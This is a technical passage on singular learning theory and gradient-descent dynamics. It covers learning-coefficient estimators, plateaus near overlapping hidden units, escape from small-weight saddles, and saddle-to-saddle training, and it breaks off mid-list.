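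Even when all the conditions hold, the method can underestimate the full coefficient. Shirodkar gives the example of a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean $(ua,u^3)$, for which $K=\tfrac12(u^2a^2+u^6)$. Along the line $a=0$, $k$ is 3 and the predicted contribution is $\tfrac16$, but at neighbouring points with $a\neq0$, $k$ is 1. The full model has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, the same values as for $K=a^2b^2$.

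In a linear network with 6 inputs, 8 hidden units and 4 outputs, the measured slope along a prescribed path was $1.96\pm0.07$, which gives a contribution of 0.253, compared with the theoretical value of 0.25. The method failed on ordinary training runs, where the slopes did not settle at the predicted even integers and a spurious group appeared near 1.4. One reason is that the matrix computed from loss gradients also shrinks as the remaining errors shrink. According to the paper's abstract, a single checkpoint is enough for a reading, but these runs recovered only the number of missing ranks.

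### Estimates by sampling

The more common approach estimates a local learning coefficient, the value of $\lambda$ near one trained weight setting $w^*$. It uses Watanabe's result for posteriors in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by an inverse temperature $\beta$. The free energy then contains the term $\lambda\log(n\beta)$, whose derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $\lambda/\beta$, the average excess of the total loss over its minimum. At $\beta=1/\log n$ this excess is $\lambda\log n$, so the average loss estimates the free energy without prior knowledge of $\lambda$.

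Solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies to transformers:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The average is over weights sampled near $w^*$, usually by gradient steps with added noise, and a quadratic penalty keeps the samples close. Unlike the Fisher slope, this method doesn't require knowing a direction in advance, and it gives a total for every type of singularity. The result depends on the sampler, which *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune for numerical stability. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, whose exact coefficients are known, and found that samplers with adaptive step sizes performed best.

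*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) tested estimators on $K=u^2v^2$ with $n\beta=10^4$, which corresponds to about 117,000 observations. Even with noiseless losses and the exact minimum, the estimate was $0.398\pm0.042$, below the true value of 0.5. Most of the gap comes from the $\log\log n$ term, since the exact average at this temperature is 0.43. By Cai's approximation for samples centred on the singularity, getting within 0.01 of 0.5 would require $n\beta$ of about $10^{41}$.

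For real networks, evaluating the loss on small batches of data adds noise. Cai therefore uses the variance of the loss, which needs no reference value $L_n(w^*)$, and subtracts the part due to batch noise. In five small ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this correction lowered the average estimate after 40 epochs (passes through the data) from 801 to 180. The estimator based on average loss gave 117, 253 or 503, also after 40 epochs, depending on the reference loss.

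After one epoch, estimates using the usual reference averaged $-3{,}161$, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. The weights were still on a slope, so the samples drifted downhill to losses below that of $w^*$. For this reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) interprets the estimate as a learning coefficient only when the weights are near a local minimum.

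## How gradient descent slows down near redundant hidden units

Singularities can slow training even when the best weights are far from them, because gradient descent may pass close to one on the way. Amari's cone is a good first example, since its gradient flow consists of two short equations.

### Training on the cone

On the cone with $c=1$, the model's mean is $(\xi,\ \xi\cos\theta,\ \xi\sin\theta)$. Let the target be $\xi=1$, $\theta=0$, so that the data have mean $(1,1,0)$. Apart from a constant due to noise, the expected loss is half the squared distance between the two means,

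$$L=1-\xi(1+\cos\theta)+\xi^2,$$

and gradient flow gives

$$\dot\xi=1+\cos\theta-2\xi,\qquad \dot\theta=-\xi\sin\theta .$$

Near the tip, $\xi$ can still change at a rate of order 1, but $\theta$ changes at a rate proportional to $\xi$. So for any given angle, $\xi$ quickly settles near the value where its rate of change is zero, $\xi=(1+\cos\theta)/2$. Amari and colleagues call this curve the slow manifold, because training reaches it quickly and then moves along it slowly.

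The substitution $s=\tan(\theta/2)$ gives the time this takes. It turns $1+\cos\theta$ into $2/(1+s^2)$ and the second equation into $\dot s=-\xi s$. On the slow manifold $\xi=1/(1+s^2)$, so the time needed to go from $s_0$ to $s_1$ is

$$t=\int_{s_1}^{s_0}\left(\frac1s+s\right)ds=\ln\frac{s_0}{s_1}+\frac{s_0^2-s_1^2}{2}.$$

| Starting angle | $s_0$ | $\xi$ on the slow manifold | Time to reach 90° |
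|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 1.73 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 150° | 3.73 | 0.067 | 7.8 |
| 175° | 22.9 | 0.0019 | 265 |
| 179° | 115 | 0.00008 | 6,570 |

The term $s_0^2/2$ accounts for most of the longer times. It is close to $2/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gap in radians between the starting angle and 180°, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the time. The loss on the slow manifold is $1-\xi^2$. For a start at 175°, the loss plateaus above 0.99 for 260 of the 265 time units.

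When the angle is almost opposite to the target, the loss is lowest at a small amplitude, and a small amplitude slows the correction of the angle. The whole gradient vanishes at only one point on the line $\xi=0$, the critical point at $\theta=180°$. Everywhere else on the line, $\dot\xi=1+\cos\theta$ is positive, so the weights move off it.

The formula applies to training that starts on the slow manifold, but even there $\xi$ lags a little behind the curve, and integrating the full equations from 150° gives 8.6 time units instead of the formula's 7.8. Amari and colleagues plotted the loss for a start at $\theta=150°$ with a much larger amplitude, $\xi=1.5$. Since $\dot s=-\xi s$, the angle changes quickly when the amplitude is large. By the time $\xi$ reaches its lowest value, about 0.30, the angle has already fallen to about 114°, and it reaches 90° after 2.7 units. The loss drops from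 3.0 to 0.96 in the first unit, then takes another 1.7 units to fall to 0.76. The plateau in their plot is clear but mild compared with the one from a start near the tip.

On the other half of the cone, where $\xi$ is negative, the same equation increases $s$. A trajectory that starts at $\xi=-1.5$ and $\theta=90°$ crosses the tip with $\theta$ at about 115°, farther from the target than at the start.

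Amari and colleagues found the same attraction and delay in a hidden unit with two inputs, incoming weights of length 1 and a fixed bias of 0.5. Training with natural gradient did not plateau in either model.

### Splitting one unit into two

In a network with two hidden units, the critical points near a singularity form lines. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved this in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* for any training data and a wide class of losses and activation functions.

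Suppose that $\tilde v\varphi(\tilde w\cdot x)$ is the best fit that a network with one hidden unit can achieve, and let $e=y-\tilde v\varphi(\tilde w\cdot x)$ be the error that remains. At the best fit, the derivatives of the loss with respect to $\tilde v$ and $\tilde w$ are zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi'x]=0,$$

with $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ evaluated at $\tilde w\cdot x$.

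If we replace the unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights $\tilde w$ and outgoing weights $\lambda\tilde v$ and $(1-\lambda)\tilde v$, the network still computes the same function. The derivative of the loss with respect to either outgoing weight is $-\mathbb{E}[e\varphi]$, and the derivative with respect to the first copy's incoming weights is $-\lambda\tilde v\,\mathbb{E}[e\varphi'x]$. Both are zero for every $\lambda$, including negative values and values above 1, so one critical point of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

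Many other weight settings compute the same function but are not critical points. If the second unit has outgoing weight zero and arbitrary incoming weights $w'$, it contributes nothing to the output, but the derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is $-\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi(w'\cdot x)]$. This is generally nonzero unless $w'$ equals $\pm\tilde w$, so gradient descent immediately moves the outgoing weight away from zero.

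Fukumizu and Amari found a second family of inherited critical points in networks with biases. At these points, the extra unit's outgoing weight and incoming weights are all zero, except for its bias, which can take any value. They proved that these points are saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

### Which part of the line attracts

The line of split units can contain local minima as well as saddle points. We can tell them apart by separating the two copies slightly and checking whether the loss rises. As in the description of the cusp, let $u=w_2-w_1$ be the difference between the incoming weights and $z=(v_2-v_1)/(v_1+v_2)$ the normalised difference between the outgoing weights, so $\lambda=(1-z)/2$.

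With the weighted average of the incoming weights held at $\tilde w$, separating the copies adds $\tfrac{\tilde v}{8}(1-z^2)(u\cdot x)^2\varphi''(\tilde w\cdot x)$ to the output. To second order, the loss changes by minus the average of $e$ times this addition:

$$\Delta L=-\frac{\tilde v}{8}\,(1-z^2)\,u^{T}Hu,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\left[e\,\varphi''(\tilde w\cdot x)\,xx^{T}\right].$$

The matrix $H$ has one row and one column for each incoming weight. It measures how the remaining error correlates with the change in output from separating the units. If the two are uncorrelated for every direction of separation, $H$ is zero and a small separation changes the loss only at higher order.

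The sign of $\Delta L$ depends on the product $\tilde vH$ and on whether $|z|$ is above or below 1. The table restates Fukumizu and Amari's theorem, which requires the one-unit fit to be a minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

| $\tilde vH$ | Outgoing weights of the same sign, $\lvert z\rvert<1$ | Outgoing weights of opposite signs, $\lvert z\rvert>1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues negative | Local minima | Saddle points |
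| All eigenvalues positive | Saddle points | Local minima |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | Saddle points | Saddle points |

With one input and no bias, $H$ is a single number, and part of the line consists of local minima unless that number is zero. This gave the first proof that neural networks can have local minima at finite weights that are not global minima. With more inputs, $H$ has more eigenvalues, and if even one differs in sign from the others, the whole line consists of saddle points.

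As the weights move along the line, a local minimum can become a saddle point even though the network still computes the same function. The whole line is one point in function space, and both better and worse functions lie arbitrarily close to it. Near the middle of the line, however, the network can reach only one of the two leaves that meet at the cusp. If all the better functions lie on the other leaf, the weights are at a local minimum.

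The sign of $\tilde vH$ has a simple interpretation when the target is itself a two-unit network whose units are nearly the same. Call its separation $u_*$ and its normalised difference $z_*$, and take one input. The remaining error is then $\tfrac{\tilde v}{8}(1-z_*^2)u_*^2$ times the part of $x^2\varphi''$ that a one-unit network cannot fit by adjusting its two weights. Writing $M$ for the mean square of that part gives

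$$\tilde vH\approx\frac{\tilde v^2}{8}\,(1-z_*^2)\,u_*^2\,M .$$

If the target's outgoing weights have opposite signs, gradient descent is attracted to the part of the line where the network's outgoing weights have the same sign, and vice versa. Training can therefore get stuck when the network's combination of signs differs from the target's.

For a tanh unit with $\tilde v=\tilde w=1$ and standard normal inputs, $M$ is about 0.015. For the target $2\tanh(1.1x)-\tanh(1.2x)$, $H$ is about $-0.00014$. On the middle of the line, the one-unit fit settles with a time constant of about 90 time units, while the gap between the two copies closes with a time constant of about 14,000.

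The loss at this line is less than one millionth, so the delay would not be noticeable on a loss curve. The formula for $\tilde vH$ implies that as the target's units approach each other, the time scale grows like $1/u_*^2$ and the height of the plateau falls like $u_*^4$. Plateaus are noticeable only when the target's units are well separated, and the expansion is only qualitatively useful for such targets.

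### Inherited critical points in wider networks

A larger network inherits critical points in the same way from every smaller one. When a critical point of a network with $r$ hidden units is embedded in a network with $m$ units, each of the $m$ units is a copy of one of the $r$ originals, and every original has at least one copy. The copies of an original share its incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to the original's. For a single output, the $m$ outgoing weights have to satisfy $r$ equations, which leaves a flat set of dimension $m-r$.

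*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* counts the assignments:

$$N(r,m)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}(-1)^{r-i}\binom ri\,i^m .$$

For $r=1$ and $m=2$ this gives 1, the single line of the previous example. A two-unit critical point becomes 6 lines in a three-unit network, because there are three choices of which two units are copies of the same original and two choices of which original they copy.

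When a target needs four hidden units and the network has five, the weight settings that fit the target perfectly form 360 flat sets. The table shows how many flat sets the network inherits from one critical point of each smaller network.

| Hidden units in the smaller network | Inherited sets | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 2 |

The size of the target affects the ratio of sets produced by smaller networks' critical points to sets of perfect fits. If the target needs 30 units and the network has 31, a single critical point of the 29-unit network produces about 6.6 times as many sets as there are sets of perfect fits. If the network has 300 units, the ratio for all the smaller networks combined is below 0.00004, provided the number of their critical points does not grow too fast.

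In an accompanying experiment with a four-unit target, 5-unit networks reached a perfect fit from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-unit networks always did. The counts of flat sets are consistent with this result but do not explain it on their own, because they don't show how many starting points each set attracts.

The attracting part also exists when a unit is split into more than two copies. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, derive the Hessian for any number of copies. The curvature in the directions that separate the copies is a product of the matrix $-\tilde vH$ and a matrix that depends only on how the copies share the outgoing weight. It follows from their formula that if all eigenvalues of $\tilde vH$ are negative, the local minima are the settings in which every copy has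 a positive share. With three copies, these settings form a triangle instead of the segment formed with two. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the local minima are the settings in which exactly one share is positive and the rest are negative.

These results require a smooth activation and a single output. Fukumizu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, copying a ReLU unit produces only saddle points. By contrast, adding a ReLU unit that is off for every training example preserves a local minimum, because a small change to that unit's weights doesn't affect the training loss.

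### Equations for the slow motion

The Hessian determines which part of the line attracts but not where a trajectory ends up or how long it takes. For this, Amari and colleagues follow the two differences $u$ and $z$ during training. With learning rate $\eta$, the averaged gradient updates of the original weights are

$$\dot w_i=\eta\,v_i\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x],\qquad \dot v_i=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)].$$

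The total outgoing weight $v=v_1+v_2$ and the weighted average $w$ of the incoming weights change quickly, much as $\xi$ does on the cone. They settle near $\tilde v$ and $\tilde w$, the values that give the best one-unit fit. The remaining step is to find $\dot u$ and $\dot z$ with $v$ and $w$ fixed at those values.

In the new coordinates, $w_1=w-\tfrac12(1+z)u$ and $w_2=w+\tfrac12(1-z)u$, while $v_1=\tfrac12(1-z)v$ and $v_2=\tfrac12(1+z)v$. Subtract $\dot w_1$ from $\dot w_2$ and expand $\varphi'$ to first order in $u$. The leading term is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[e\varphi'x]$, which is zero at the best one-unit fit. The next term gives

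$$\dot u=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\tilde v\,(1-z^2)\,Hu .$$

For $z$, expand $\dot v_2-\dot v_1$ and $\dot v_1+\dot v_2$ to second order. The two conditions on the one-unit fit again remove the lower-order terms, leaving $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}z\,u^THu$ and $\tfrac{\eta}{4}(1+z^2)\,u^THu$. Differentiating $z=(v_2-v_1)/v$ combines them into

$$\dot z=-\frac{\eta}{4\tilde v}\,z\,(z^2+3)\,u^{T}Hu .$$

The number $u^THu$ is the value of $H$ along the direction in which the units differ. The first equation is linear in $u$ and the second is quadratic, so when the units are close together, $z$ moves much more slowly than $u$. Both rates are zero at $u=0$, as they must be on a line of critical points.

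Keeping $v$ and $w$ fixed is an approximation. Amari and colleagues note that in an exact treatment both would readjust as $u$ and $z$ change, and they rely on simulations to justify the simpler version. If $w$ readjusts instantly, the rate of $u$ is divided by $1+z^2$, which at most halves it between $z=-1$ and $z=1$. The signs stay the same and agree with the Hessian.

Dividing one equation by the other removes $H$. The result can be integrated exactly:

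$$|u|^2=\frac43\,\tilde v^2\log\frac{(z^2+3)^2}{|z|}+\text{constant}.$$

The right side is smallest at $|z|=1$. Trajectories therefore have the same shape for every target, and $H$ affects only their direction and speed.

### When the target needs only one unit

Suppose first that the target is a one-unit function, so the two-unit network has one more unit than it needs. Every point of the line then fits the target perfectly, and so do the settings in which one outgoing weight is zero. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analyse this case in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*.

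Apart from noise, the remaining error comes entirely from the separation of the units, so it shrinks as they merge. Since the error is of order $|u|^2$, so is $H$, and the equations become

$$\dot u=O(|u|^3),\qquad \dot z=O(|u|^4).$$

For one input, the first equation has the form $\dot u=-\kappa u^3$ with $\kappa=\tfrac{\eta}{16}\tilde v^2(1-z^2)^2M$ near $z=0$, where $M$ is the same mean square as before. Treating $z$ as constant gives

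$$\frac1{u(t)^2}=\frac1{u(0)^2}+2\kappa t .$$

The gap between the units eventually shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. The expected squared error is of order $u^4$, so it falls like $t^{-2}$. Its rate of change is of order $u^6$, as Amari and colleagues state. Near a minimum of a regular model, the error would fall exponentially, so each further 100-fold reduction would take the same amount of time. Here, each further 100-fold reduction takes nine times as long as all the training before it.

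For the target $\tanh(x)$ with standard normal inputs and equal outgoing weights, $2\kappa$ is about 0.0019 at learning rate 1. The gap takes about 6,200 time units to narrow from 0.5 to 0.25, and another 25,000 to reach 0.125.

When gradient descent fits a mixture of two Gaussians to data from a single Gaussian, the distance between the two centres also shrinks at a rate proportional to its cube, while the mixing proportions hardly change.

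It is less clear where training ends. In the equations, a trajectory that starts close to the line ends on it. However, Amari and colleagues report an analysis by Park, Inoue and Okada in which trajectories approach settings with one outgoing weight equal to zero. The outcome may depend on how much the two units' incoming weights differ at the start. If they differ clearly, one unit's outgoing weight can shrink to zero exponentially fast, because changing that weight changes the output at first order.

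### When the target needs both units

If the target requires two different units, the one-unit fit leaves an error that does not vanish as the units merge, so $H$ is roughly constant near the line. In the case of one input with $\tilde v$ positive and $H$ negative, $\tilde vH$ is negative.

For $|z|<1$, the equation for $\dot u$ makes the gap between the units shrink exponentially. Meanwhile $|z|$ grows more and more slowly, because $\dot z$ is proportional to $u^2$, and the trajectory converges to a point on the line. For $|z|>1$, the factor $1-z^2$ is negative and the gap grows. The part of the line with $|z|<1$ therefore attracts a set of starting points with positive volume, while weights near the part with $|z|>1$ move away. In dynamical systems theory, such a line is called a Milnor attractor.

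The parts meet at the boundaries $z=1$ and $z=-1$, where one outgoing weight is zero. A trajectory that crosses either boundary with $u\neq0$ escapes, and the trajectory formula shows which starting points lead to this. With $\tilde v=1$ and a start at $z=0.8$, a trajectory ends on the line if its initial gap is below about 0.21, and crosses the boundary and leaves if the gap is larger. For example, an initial gap of 0.1 leads to an endpoint at $z\approx0.82$.

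Gradient flow that reaches the attracting part never leaves it, so the loss stays above its minimum. For the stall to be only a plateau, something must move the weights away. Fukumizu and Amari proposed that noise does this. When each update uses a single example, the weights wander randomly along the line until they reach a saddle point. This random walk takes a long time, and Amari and colleagues add that $z$ fluctuates very slowly when $u$ is small.

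A plateau can also arise without noise, if a trajectory narrowly misses the attracting part. Let $u_1$ be the gap with which it crosses the wall $z=1$. Near the wall, the formula gives $u^2\approx u_1^2+\tilde v^2(1-z)^2$, and $z$ moves at the rate $\eta|H|u^2/\tilde v$. Integrating across the wall gives a passage time of about

$$\frac{\pi}{\eta\,|H|\,u_1}.$$

Halving the gap at the crossing doubles the length of the plateau, so trajectories with arbitrarily long plateaus lie next to trajectories that never leave the plateau.

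If $H$ has eigenvalues of both signs, neither part of the line attracts. The units may approach each other along some directions, but the gap between them grows exponentially along others. This is an ordinary saddle point, and the delay grows only logarithmically as the initial gap along those other directions shrinks.

Amari and colleagues (2018) argue that $-\tilde vH$ is positive definite "in many cases". They reason that the Hessian of the one-unit fit is positive definite and that $-\tilde vH$ is one of its two terms. But the other term, an average of outer products, is always positive semidefinite, so the sum can be positive definite even when $-\tilde vH$ is not. With one input, $H$ is a number, and one part of the line always attracts. With many inputs, the argument doesn't settle whether any part attracts, and having several outputs changes the question further.

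Mixtures of Gaussians show that a line of overlaps need not have an attracting part. If the data come from two Gaussians whose centres are $u_*$ apart, with proportions $p_*$ and $1-p_*$, the gap in a model with proportions $p$ and $1-p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot u\approx\eta\,p(1-p)\,p_*(1-p_*)\,u_*^2\,u$$

when it is small. All the factors are positive, so the overlap always repels. The model and the target lie on the same leaf, the only one that mixtures have.

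Training can still be slow in such a mixture. Amari and colleagues simulated a target with $u_*=0.75$ and $p_*=0.7$, starting from $u=0.9$ and $p=0.6$. They held the overall mean at its true value and drew a million samples for each gradient step. The parameters moved quickly to the curve $u^2p(1-p)=u_*^2p_*(1-p_*)$, where the mixture has the right variance, then slowly along it until the skewness was also right. The delay has the same cause as on the cone, since variance depends on the second power of the small gap and skewness on the third.

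### Simulations with two hidden units

Fukumizu and Amari tested their theorem on a network with one input, two logistic units and no biases, the case where part of the line must attract gradient descent. The plateaus seen in larger simulations need not involve an attracting part.

In 2003, Inoue and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units. According to Amari and colleagues, the two units' incoming weights first approached each other near the best one-unit fit, stayed there for a while, and then separated. In their 2018 paper, Amari and colleagues trained a two-unit network with 1,000 inputs on a target of the same form. The loss stayed on a plateau for roughly the first 2,000 steps, while the two incoming weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The outgoing weights never came close to zero, so this plateau belongs to the overlap singularity, not the elimination singularity.

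Both experiments confirm that plateaus coincide with overlap between hidden units. A pair of units may merge and separate again because the weights pass an ordinary saddle point, or because noise helps them leave a Milnor attractor. The loss curve alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, returned to the two-unit model and added noise to the data. Their network is $v_1\tanh(w_1x)+v_2\tanh(w_2x)$, and the target is $2\tanh(x)$, which needs only one unit. They drew 100 inputs from a standard normal distribution and made two data sets, one without noise and one with noise of standard deviation 0.2. They ran full-batch gradient descent on each fixed data set for two million steps, so the gradient was exact.

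The runs went through the same sequence. The weights first approached a singular region, where the loss stayed on a plateau. They then moved close to values that produce the target function and changed very slowly. With noisy data, they eventually left this neighbourhood and settled at values that fit the noise. Maleknia and Sato call this a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario. Since the target needs only one unit, the first saddle most likely comes from the network that computes zero.

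The runs with and without noise were almost identical at first, so the noise had an effect only late in training. The training error without noise levelled off near the target and then fell again, as expected from the power law, but with noise it stayed flat. At the target weights, the training loss averages $0.2^2/2=0.02$. In a regular model, fitting noise with four weights would lower it by only about 0.0008, too little to see on a logarithmic plot.

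Unit splitting explains the second saddle. Maleknia and Sato prove that with noisy data the exact target weights are almost surely not a critical point. But the best one-unit fit to the 100 noisy observations is close to the target, and splitting its unit gives a line of critical points. The remaining error there is almost pure noise, so $H$ is an average of 100 random terms. Its typical size is proportional to $\tau/\sqrt n$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ the number of observations. The time to leave the line should therefore grow like $\sqrt n/\tau$, so a hundred times as much data would make this stage about ten times as long.

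The paper's broader claim is doubtful for the same reason. Maleknia and Sato prove that under certain conditions the global minimum of the training loss is unique up to swaps and sign flips. They conclude that training reaches it from almost every starting point, failing only where units are exactly identical. But their network has one input and no biases, so $H$ is a number. If $H$ is not zero, part of the split line consists of local minima, by the theorem of Fukumizu and Amari. These minima attract a positive volume of starting points.

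Whether typical runs end there depends on the sign of $H$, which varies with the noise in the data. If $H$ is negative, the same-sign part of the line attracts, and a network that approaches the target with two positive outgoing weights will stop at the one-unit fit. All the reported runs reached the same overfitted solution, but they used a single noisy data set. Repeating the experiment with many draws of the noise would show how often training ends at the second stage. Stopping there would usually be better for a target that needs only one unit, because the one-unit fit can fit less of the noise.

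## Plateaus that start from small initial weights

Training can also begin on a plateau. In Maleknia and Sato's runs, the saddle point where all weights are zero most likely caused the first stall. Any run with small enough initial weights begins near this saddle point, and the time it takes to leave depends on how many layers have small initial weights.

### Why zero is the most degenerate point

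In a fully connected network with $L$ layers of weights, no biases and an activation $\sigma$ with $\sigma(0)=0$, such as tanh or ReLU, the overlap and elimination singularities all meet at the point where every weight is zero. They meet there because each hidden unit has zero incoming and outgoing weights, so all the units in a layer coincide. Every swap and sign flip leaves this point fixed.

The signal passes through the layers in turn, so their weights multiply. If all weights have size about $t$, the output is of order $t^L$ and its gradient is of order $t^{L-1}$. The entries of $G$ are then of order $t^{2(L-1)}$, and $G$ is the zero matrix when all weights are zero. In the notation of Shirodkar's rule, $k$ is at least $L$ in every direction.

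The slope of the loss also shrinks like $t^{L-1}$. With two layers, the Hessian at zero has negative eigenvalues if the inputs correlate with the targets, so the weights move away from zero exponentially fast. With three or more layers, the Hessian is zero too, so the loss is flat to second order in every direction.

Small individual weights don't necessarily put the network near this saddle. Standard initialization schemes draw each weight at random with a variance of about one over the number of inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs has weights of about 0.03. Summing over 1,000 inputs offsets the small weights, so the layer roughly preserves the size of the signal. Training starts near the saddle only if some layers shrink the signal.

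### The waiting time for a chain of weights

A chain with one weight per layer is enough to show how long the wait lasts. Let the output be $f=w_1w_2\cdots w_r\,x$ with $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, write $p$ for the product of the weights, and let $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}[yx]$ be positive. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives

$$\dot w_i=(\Gamma-p)\,\frac{p}{w_i}.$$

Multiplying by $2w_i$ shows that every $w_i^2$ changes at the same rate, $2(\Gamma-p)p$. The differences between the squared weights therefore stay constant, and weights that start equal remain equal. If all of them have the value $w$, then

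$$\dot w=(\Gamma-w^r)\,w^{r-1}\approx\Gamma\,w^{r-1}$$

as long as $w^r$ is much smaller than $\Gamma$. The time needed to grow from $\epsilon$ to a fixed small level $c$ is

$$t\approx\frac1\Gamma\begin{cases}c-\epsilon & r=1,\\[2pt] \log(c/\epsilon) & r=2,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon^{-(r-2)}-c^{-(r-2)}}{r-2} & r\ge3.\end{cases}$$

The table evaluates this formula for $\Gamma=1$ and $c=0.5$.

| Starting weight $\epsilon$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ | $r=3$ | $r=4$ |
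|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 98 | 4,998 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 998 | 499,998 |

With two weights, each doubling of $w$ takes the same time, but with four small weights, the first doubling takes about three quarters of the time until the loss drops. The output is proportional to $w^4$, so it is still tiny after that doubling, and the loss stays flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

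If the product of the weights starts negative, all the squared weights first shrink at the same rate. The smallest weight must pass through zero and change sign before the chain can grow. If all the weights have exactly the same magnitude, they approach zero together and never grow again.

### The law for deep networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the same law, up to constant factors, for deep networks with smooth activations. In their setting, the first $r$ layers start at scale $\epsilon$ and the remaining $L-r$ at scale one. The exponent depends only on $r$. A ten-layer network with two layers at scale $\epsilon$ stays on the plateau for a time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If all ten layers start at that scale, the time is of order $\epsilon^{-8}$.

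The theorem covers gradient flow on squared error for fully connected networks with a single output and no biases. The activation must be smooth near zero, with $\sigma(0)=0$, a positive slope at zero and a bounded derivative everywhere. Tanh and the smooth ReLU variants GELU and SiLU meet these conditions, but ReLU does not. The inputs must have mean zero and bounded higher moments.

The starting weights must also make each small layer shrink the signal by a factor of order $\epsilon$, while the other layers pass it on without shrinking it. The correlation between the network's initial output and the linear part of the target must be positive and of order at least $\epsilon^r$. Reversing the signs of the output weights reverses the sign of this correlation, so random weights with a symmetric distribution fail this condition at least half the time. In those cases the correlation must first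 rise through zero, as in the chain.

The proof reduces the network to the chain. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow conserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers, just as it does for single weights. With a smooth activation, this difference is no longer exactly conserved, and the error depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the input to a unit. For tanh this expression is about $-\tfrac23z^3$, which at $z=0.1$ is less than 1% of $\tanh(z)$ in size. Rawal and DeWeese show that the error stays negligible until the escape. The small layers therefore grow together, while the other layers change only by order $c^2$ and are nearly constant.

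With several inputs, $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the average product of the target and the input. Doubling $\Gamma$ halves the wait. If the target is a sum of several features, each contributes its own vector, and these vectors can partly cancel. For example, if two vectors of equal length are 150 degrees apart, $\Gamma$ is about a quarter of what it would be if they pointed the same way, so the wait is about four times as long. For a target such as $x^2$ with symmetrically distributed inputs, $\Gamma$ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

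The network escapes the plateau only once at this stage, even when there are several features. With a single output, its nearly linear function grows along one direction, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, so its overlaps with all the features grow in fixed proportion.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law in simulations with $r$ from 1 to 6 and 12 random starts per condition. For each $r$, they fitted the one unknown constant to the runs with the smallest initial weights, and the law then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. In another test, at $r=4$, they raised the ratio of initial scale to escape threshold from 0.12 to 0.60, which the law predicts will shorten the wait about 38-fold. The law also predicts that the constant will not change. It rose by less than 10% for tanh, GELU and SiLU, mostly at the largest scales, where the assumption of small weights is weakest.

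The evidence for the role of $\Gamma$ was even stronger. Across 18 combinations of input distribution and target, predictions from $\Gamma$ had an average error of 0.81%. Adding up the lengths of the features' contributions, which ignores cancellation, gave an error of 49%.

The experiments also used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\Gamma$ computed directly from the data. With a constant set on a single MNIST condition, the law predicted escape times on both data sets, and agreement was similar for targets built from the class labels. The predictions also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for training on small batches. The small layers in all these experiments were made small by design, so the results confirm the law but don't show how often ordinary training meets its conditions.

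### Sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves

After leaving zero, the weights can stall again at other saddle points. To see why training would go near them, suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. They get identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero, as the one-unit tanh network does at $a=b=0$. Both facts hold for any data and any loss.

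These invariant sets are smaller than the singular regions that contain them. If two units share incoming weights but have different outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, their incoming weights move at rates proportional to $v_1$ and $v_2$, so they generally separate. For two tanh units with ten inputs, the overlap singularity has dimension 12, while the invariant set inside it has dimension 11 because the outgoing weights must also be equal.

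Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) prove in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* that in generic two-layer networks, symmetry accounts for every set that gradient flow preserves for all data and losses. Their smallest example, $a_1e^{w_1x}+a_2e^{w_2x}$, has just three such sets: the whole parameter space, the set where the two units are identical, and its complement.

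A trajectory that passes close to one of these sets moves for a while almost as if it were on the set. During that time, the network trains like a smaller one and approaches the smaller network's best fit, which is also a critical point of the full network's loss. Training stalls there until the small differences between units have grown enough to bring another unit into use, and then the loss drops. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle training. Each stage brings more units into use, so the function the network computes becomes more complex during training.

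Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other kinds of unit, including convolutional kernels and attention heads. They also find larger invariant sets for particular activations. ReLU units stay proportional to each other if they start that way, and in linear networks any linear dependence between units persists. Each architecture therefore has its own measure of complexity:

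- in linear networks, the rank of the matrix that the network computes;
- in ReLU networks, the number of kinks in the function;
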